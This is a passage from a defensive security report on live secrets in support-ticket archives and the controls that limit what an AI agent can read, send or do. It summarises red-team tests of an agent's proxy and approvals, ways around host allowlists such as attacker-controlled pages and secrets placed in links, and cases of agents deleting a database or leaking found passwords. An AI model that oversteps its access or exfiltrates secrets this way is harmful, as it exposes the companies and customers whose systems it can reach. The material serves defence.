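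On the issue-report dataset, IssueGuard had a precision of 92.5%, compared with 55.4% for TruffleHog and 49.1% for Gitleaks, and all three had a recall of at least 90%. The comparison favours IssueGuard because its model had trained on other examples from the same dataset. The 51% precision from the 178 projects is probably closer to what users would see, but that test produced only one false warning per 60 reports. A writer can usually dismiss such a warning quickly, whereas a security team that gets the alert a year later may have to ask other people about it.

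Rahman and colleagues also asked 50 people to submit ten issue reports each, half of them with the extension. Although the instructions told participants to look for secrets, 66% submitted secrets they had overlooked when checking by hand. People who aren't looking for secrets would probably miss more. The extension flagged the overlooked secrets in the other half of the test, but the researchers don't report how many secrets participants submitted despite the warnings, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

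GitLab can warn users before they post a secret, contrary to Rahman and colleagues' claim that neither GitHub nor GitLab can. GitLab's *Client-side secret detection* describes a check of issue and merge request descriptions and comments that is on by default for all users, and *Secret Detection*, from the older documentation for version 16.0, already lists such a check. It runs entirely in the browser, so the text stays there until the user posts it. However, the check relies on patterns, so it will miss most plain passwords, and users can ignore the warning.

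HAR files need a different tool, because customers can't be expected to find a token in thousands of lines. A HAR cleaning tool goes through the file and replaces the values in the fields that usually hold secrets, such as cookies and authorization headers:

```
before: {"name": "Cookie", "value": "session=EXAMPLE-c71e"}
after:  {"name": "Cookie", "value": "session=[token 1]"}
```

If the tool replaces every occurrence of a token with the same label, the support engineer can still see whether the session changed during the recording. The tool should run on the customer's computer before the file is uploaded, because otherwise the support system holds the original until it is cleaned.

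A tool that removes only known fields will miss a token in an unusual place, so it is safer to keep only what the engineer needs, such as the status and timings for the slow export. Diagnosing a login problem may require more of the file. In that case, the customer can log out after making the recording, which on most sites ends the session and stops the token in the file from working.

Staff will keep pasting passwords into tickets if they have no other quick way to share them. The best alternative is to write where the password is stored, for example "the export_job password is in the secrets manager under billing". Colleagues with permission can then fetch it, but nobody else can get it from the ticket. For people without access to the manager, some tools create a link that shows a secret once and then expires. The link should require a login, because otherwise an agent or a stranger who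 opens it first gets the password.

Shorter retention limits how much old text an intruder or agent can search. If the company had deleted closed tickets after two years, the database password would no longer be in its archive. But the support agent needs old tickets to answer questions. As a compromise, the company could delete attachments and pasted logs after 30 days and keep the written description of the fix. Deletion helps most with passwords that nobody changes. It would have done little for Okta's customers, because the intruder took session tokens from recent files.

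## Limiting what an agent can read and what a found secret can do

A company that scans its tickets will still miss some secrets, and staff will paste new ones. It therefore also needs controls that work when nobody has noticed a live secret in a ticket. Some of these controls make the secret less useful to whoever finds it, and others limit what an AI agent can read, send or do.

### Secrets that expire

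Suppose an engineer pastes a secret into a ticket and an agent reads the ticket a week later. An API key that works for a year would almost certainly still work, because the chance that it had less than a week left when the engineer pasted it is 7 in 365, or about 2%. A token that works for 15 minutes would have expired long before the agent read it.

The lifetime also determines how many live secrets build up in the archive. On an average day, the number is

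live secrets = secrets pasted per week × average weeks left when pasted.

The table assumes that staff paste two secrets a week, each at a random point in its life, and that every secret stops working on time:

| Lifetime | Chance that it works a week after the paste | Live secrets in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 52 |
| 30 days | 77% | 4 |
| 1 week | 0% | 1 |
| 1 hour | 0% | 0.006 |
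| 15 minutes | 0% | 0.0015 |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from replacing yearly keys with weekly ones. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare issued new secrets for its outside integrations and began rotating them every week.

A short lifetime gives much less protection if the agent reads tickets as they arrive. If the agent opens a new ticket ten seconds after someone pastes a 15-minute token, the token has a 99% chance of still working.

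A short-lived token can also come with a longer-lived one. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, gives a sample login server response containing an access token that expires after about 45 minutes and a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. If an engineer pastes the whole response into a ticket, the refresh token may work long after the access token has expired.

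### Secrets that open less

A token's scope is the set of actions it allows. If the export job's account can only read the customer table, nobody can use its password to delete the table. But read-only access can still lead to other systems. In the chain from the closed ticket to the backups, reading the staging database was enough to find the cloud key.

Developers can easily choose a scope that is too wide. Auth0, which sells login software, provides sample code for an agent tool that lists a user's upcoming calendar events. The code requests Google's "calendar.events" scope, which also allows changes to events, although Google offers a read-only version. A token's owner may also misjudge its scope, as PocketOS did with the token its agent used to delete a database.

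A company can also limit where a secret works. The customer database could accept export_job only from the export server's address, so the password in the ticket would fail from anywhere else. Cloudflare recommends address limits like this for connections between companies. In the Drift case, the attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases from a server at DigitalOcean, a hosting company. That request would probably have failed if Salesforce had accepted the token only from Drift's own addresses. However, the attacker had also been inside Drift's cloud environment and might then have sent the request from there instead.

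Address limits work less well for agents that another company hosts. The security firm Pluto Security, which tested Claude Tag in July 2026, warns that the agent's requests come from a range of addresses shared across Anthropic's infrastructure. If a database accepts the whole range, the address limit doesn't separate the customer's own agent from other Anthropic traffic.

### Tokens that need a private key

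DPoP, the standard by Fett and colleagues (RFC 9449), turns a bearer credential into one that works only for the program that received it:

1. The program creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It signs its request for a token with the private key, and the login server ties the token to the public key.
3. For each later request, the program signs a new proof. This contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token, which is a short code calculated from it.
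4. The receiving service checks that the proof matches the request and that its signature comes from the key tied to the token.

The program never sends the private key, so a log of its requests doesn't contain it. If an engineer pastes the failed export's headers into a ticket, a reader gets the token and one proof. That proof works only for the same method and address, and only for the short period the service allows. If the service also records the identifier of each proof it receives, the reader can't reuse the proof at all.

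An engineer can't rerun a curl command that a colleague pasted, because its proof is out of date, so they need their own token and key. Someone in a hurry might paste the private key as well, unless the device stores it in a form that nobody can copy.

DPoP doesn't protect against code that runs inside the program holding the key. Fett and colleagues give the example of malicious code in a web page, which can sign proofs without copying the key. The code can also sign proofs dated in the future and send them out with the token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just issued. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop may also be able to use keys without copying them if it can run the programs that hold them.

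*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to tie an access token to a certificate. The program presents the certificate when it connects and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service compares a hash of the certificate with the one linked to the token, and must reject the request if they differ. But the service has to ask for the certificate during connection setup, before it sees the token, so someone must configure it to do so in advance. And if a program that normally uses bound tokens requests a token without presenting a certificate, the login server may issue an unbound one, which works for anybody who has it.

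Both standards cover OAuth tokens, so they don't help with a database password or an ordinary session cookie in a HAR file. The service that accepts the token also has to support them, so a company whose supplier offers only bearer tokens can't add the protection on its own. WorkOS, another seller of login software, reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorised request.

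### Programs with no password to paste

The export job's short-lived token doesn't help much if the job gets it by presenting a password that lasts for years, because an engineer can still paste that password into a ticket or chat. Workload identity avoids this problem by identifying a program by where and how it runs instead of by a password. SPIFFE is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

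Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, describes how a payments program on AWS gets its identity. An administrator first registers four conditions. The program must run on a machine in a particular security group, in the part of the cluster called "payments", under a particular service account, and from a particular container image. Then:

1. A SPIRE helper program on the machine sends the SPIRE server an identity document from AWS. The server checks the machine's details with AWS and replies with the identities that programs on that machine may have.
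2. The payments program asks the helper for an identity, without presenting any secret.
3. The helper asks the operating system and the container software what is calling, and compares the answer with the registered conditions.
4. If they match, the helper creates a private key, the server signs a certificate for it, and the helper gives both to the program.

The certificate lasts one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. SPIRE can also issue a token, which lasts five minutes. SPIFFE advises using certificates where possible, because anyone who intercepts the token can use it.

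Vega lists logging in to a MySQL database as one use. If the software company's export job logged in this way, its connection string would contain no password, and the ticket from four years ago would have been harmless. A company that already uses Vault may not need SPIRE, because HashiCorp documents a Vault feature that issues SPIFFE tokens.

Workload identity doesn't limit what a program may do after it logs in, and Vega says limiting that is outside the project's scope. An export job with permission to delete the customer table keeps that permission. SPIFFE also relies on programs being isolated well enough that one can't steal another's credentials. Suppose an engineer lets a coding agent run commands inside the payments container to investigate a fault. Those commands meet all four conditions in Vega's example, so the helper would probably give the agent the payments program's identity.

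Vega argues that short-lived keys eliminate a wide range of attacks that use stolen secrets. This follows from how the system works, but it isn't a measurement of how many thefts the keys have prevented.

### What the agent can read

Shorter lifetimes and bound tokens depend on hundreds of separate systems, some of which will keep accepting old passwords for years. In the meantime, the company can reduce how many secrets the agent reads.

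The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. One of its examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking. Similarly, a support agent that answers questions about exports could search only tickets labelled "export", not the company's whole archive. But those are the tickets where engineers paste logs, so the agent could lose access to most of the archive and still see many of the secrets.

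Limiting the agent to what each requester can read works better when different people ask it questions. Pluto Security found that Claude Tag follows this rule for private Slack channels. A user couldn't get Claude to reveal a channel they weren't in, even if Claude was a member. The rule doesn't extend to connected tools such as Jira.

A company can also exclude from the agent's search the stores that contain the most live secrets for their size, such as incident channels, HAR files and setup pages. This fails if copies exist elsewhere. For example, an integration that posts new ticket comments in a chat channel can make comments from an excluded ticket searchable again.

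Broader settings can also undo an exclusion. Claude Tag gives a channel access to every code repository granted by any setting that applies to it, so a channel limited to one repository still gets all of them if the company-wide setting grants them. The setup screen that Pluto Security saw also recommended choosing the whole workspace over a single channel.

An agent's permissions need checking when it acts as well as when someone sets it up. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that handles tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The agent stores its permission decisions at the start, so an attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can use account functions that should require a new check each time. Pluto Security reports a milder, real example in Claude Tag, where conversations that are already running keep a connection after an administrator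 removes it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, recommends checking every action an agent takes against policy, according to a summary by the security vendor Aikido. OWASP also recommends giving each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and only the permissions its task requires.

### Masking secrets before the model reads them

Masking replaces each suspected secret with a label before the text reaches the model. The agent would read the ticket about the failed export like this:

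```
host=db1.internal port=5432 dbname=customers user=export_job password=[secret 1]
```

When a label replaces each secret in a ticket, the agent can still see which database failed and which account the job used. If the same secret always gets the same label, the agent can also tell whether two tickets involve the same password.

Masking hides only the secrets the scanner detects, but it remains practical with far more false alarms than human review does. In the test on issue reports from 178 projects, the scanner flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a security team reviewing the alerts would make about 170 unnecessary checks for every 10,000 harmless tickets. With masking, the agent would instead see a label in place of a build number in those 170 tickets, which will rarely matter. The company can therefore use stricter scanner settings than would be practical if people had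 to review the alerts.

Missed secrets are a bigger problem. That scanner found 86.7% of the secrets in the test. If an archive contains 61 live secrets, about eight would remain readable. An agent that comes across five of the 61 has a

1 − 0.867^5 ≈ 51%

chance of seeing at least one unmasked, if the misses are independent. Masking therefore removes most of the secrets but doesn't guarantee that an agent with a large archive never reads one.

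The company also has to mask secrets in everything that reaches the model. If it filters ticket text but not attachments, screenshots or command output, the agent can still read a password that appears in any of those.

### Outbound limits and credential brokers

A list of allowed hosts limits where the agent can send what it has read. Claude Tag's proxy enforces such a list and, according to Anthropic, blocks all other hosts by default.

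Pluto Security tested the block by asking Claude to contact a web page that wasn't on the list. The proxy blocked the request, and the block appeared in the company's network log. Claude's web tool also failed to read the address, so an outsider couldn't use that tool to send data out in a link. The network enforces the block, so it would still work if planted text misled the model.

There are several ways around such a list:

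- Three separate settings can each allow a host, so a narrow list in one of them has no effect if another is open.
- An allowed site may accept data from anyone. If the list includes every address ending in github.io, where GitHub hosts its users' pages, it includes pages that an attacker controls.
- Web search doesn't go through the proxy's rules. Pluto Security judges that it can't carry data out to an attacker, but it can bring in text that an outsider wrote.
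- The agent can put a secret in a link in its answer, as in the Slack AI test. A proxy around the agent doesn't control the user's browser.

The same proxy acts as a credential broker, a program that logs in to other systems for the agent. Because the model never receives the credential, the agent can't write it in a transcript or a handoff note. An administrator can also limit a credential to one host, one part of a site or read-only requests. Auth0's Token Vault instead gives the agent a limited-scope token when a tool needs one. The agent doesn't handle the user's own credentials, but the token can still end up in the agent's logs.

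If the agent finds a key in a ticket, a broker doesn't stop it from sending that key in a request to an allowed site. A stricter proxy could delete every credential the agent adds, but it would have to recognise keys in the web address and body of a request as well as in the usual header.

### Approvals and decoy keys

An organization could require a person's approval before an agent deletes or changes something important. The safest place to require it is in the system that holds the data. A coding tool may ask for confirmation before running a command it recognizes as destructive, but a request to delete a storage volume can look like any other web request. If the cloud provider asks the account's owner to confirm every deletion, that check applies regardless of which token the agent found or how it sent the request.

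Approvals also have gaps. When Pluto Security planted instructions in messages and connected tools, Claude asked the real requester to confirm before posting or changing a repository. But any channel member could set up a daily task with one plain request, without a second person's approval. Requiring approval for destructive actions also doesn't limit what an agent reads, so it can still copy a password from a ticket into a reply. For agents in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July adding live monitoring and a way to stop the agent, which help when nobody thought to require approval.

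A decoy key is a fake secret that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when someone tries it. An engineer can make one by creating a cloud account without permissions, pasting its key into an old ticket and setting an alert for any use. An attacker who tests stolen keys with a scanner such as TruffleHog would probably trigger the alert.

Decoys work best in an archive with few live secrets. Suppose a thief tries the secrets in random order. If there are d decoys and L live secrets, the chance that they try a decoy before any live secret is

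d / (d + L).

If a company plants 10 decoys among 61 live secrets, an attacker who tries them in random order has a 14% chance of trying a decoy before a live secret. If the company has revoked all but one of the live secrets, the chance is 91%. The company must still react quickly, because an attacker's agent can begin taking data within minutes.

A decoy can also show where a thief got a secret, which investigators usually can't determine. If a decoy key exists in only one Jira ticket and someone uses it, that person or their agent probably read the ticket or a copy of it. A decoy can reveal a badly behaved agent in the same way, but only if the agent uses the key. If an agent pastes the key into a reply to a customer, there is no alarm until someone tries it.

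### What narrower access costs

An agent with broad access can give better answers because the cause of a problem is often in another team's records. For example, an export may have failed because of a database change that someone mentioned only in a chat. An agent limited to export tickets would miss that change, and an engineer would have to search for it by hand. During an outage, that delay can do more harm than anything else the agent does that month. Anthropic's experience with Claude Tag also suggests that broad access helps, though Anthropic sells the product.

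The Australian Signals Directorate is much stricter and recommends agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the support agent, since tickets contain customers' personal details. The agency also suggests that organisations consider dropping low-value tasks instead of automating them.

For secrets, the conflict between these positions is smaller than it looks. An agent needs the description of the fault and the fix, but it almost never needs the password that someone pasted between them. The company can remove the password and keep the rest. It can't do the same with a customer's complaint, where the confidential part may be what the agent has to understand. The table gives a rough judgement of each control's cost, based on how it works and not on measurements:

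| Control | What the agent or its users lose |
|---|---|
| Short-lived or key-bound secrets | Nothing for the agent, but engineers can't rerun pasted commands |
| Credential broker | Very little, once someone has set it up |
| Masking | An occasional harmless number |
| Decoy keys | Nothing, unless the agent tries one |
| List of allowed hosts | Pages on sites that nobody has approved |
| Approval of destructive actions | Time, mostly on tasks that change something |
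| Excluding incident channels and HAR files | Some of the best evidence about faults |
| Access limited to one task or team | Fixes recorded by other teams |

The controls in the first four rows preserve nearly all the benefit of broad access, so it makes sense to start with them. Limiting the agent to a list of allowed hosts also sacrifices little of that benefit if it works mainly with the company's own records. If customers see the agent's answers, the company should probably also narrow what it can read, because masking misses some secrets and any customer can try to get the agent to reveal them. The company could have staff write short descriptions of past fixes, without logs, and let the agent search only those.

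The company could let an agent that helps three database engineers during outages read widely while an outage lasts, then withdraw the access. The engineers can already open the database, so a password in the agent's answer gives them little new access, and a slow answer could prolong a costly outage. The company would still need the list of allowed hosts and approval for destructive actions, because the agent could misuse a secret itself.

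Pluto Security's tests show whether some of these controls work, but not how much they worsen the agent's answers. A company could measure that by taking 200 of its own solved tickets and hiding the solutions from the agent. The agent would answer each ticket four times, once each with the full archive, the masked archive, one team's tickets and the short descriptions of fixes. Support engineers would then judge which answers solve the problem, without knowing which records the agent had used. If the answers from the masked archive are as good as those from the full one, the company has no reason to let the agent read the passwords. If the answers from one team's tickets are nearly as good, it can also narrow the agent's access with little loss in answer quality.
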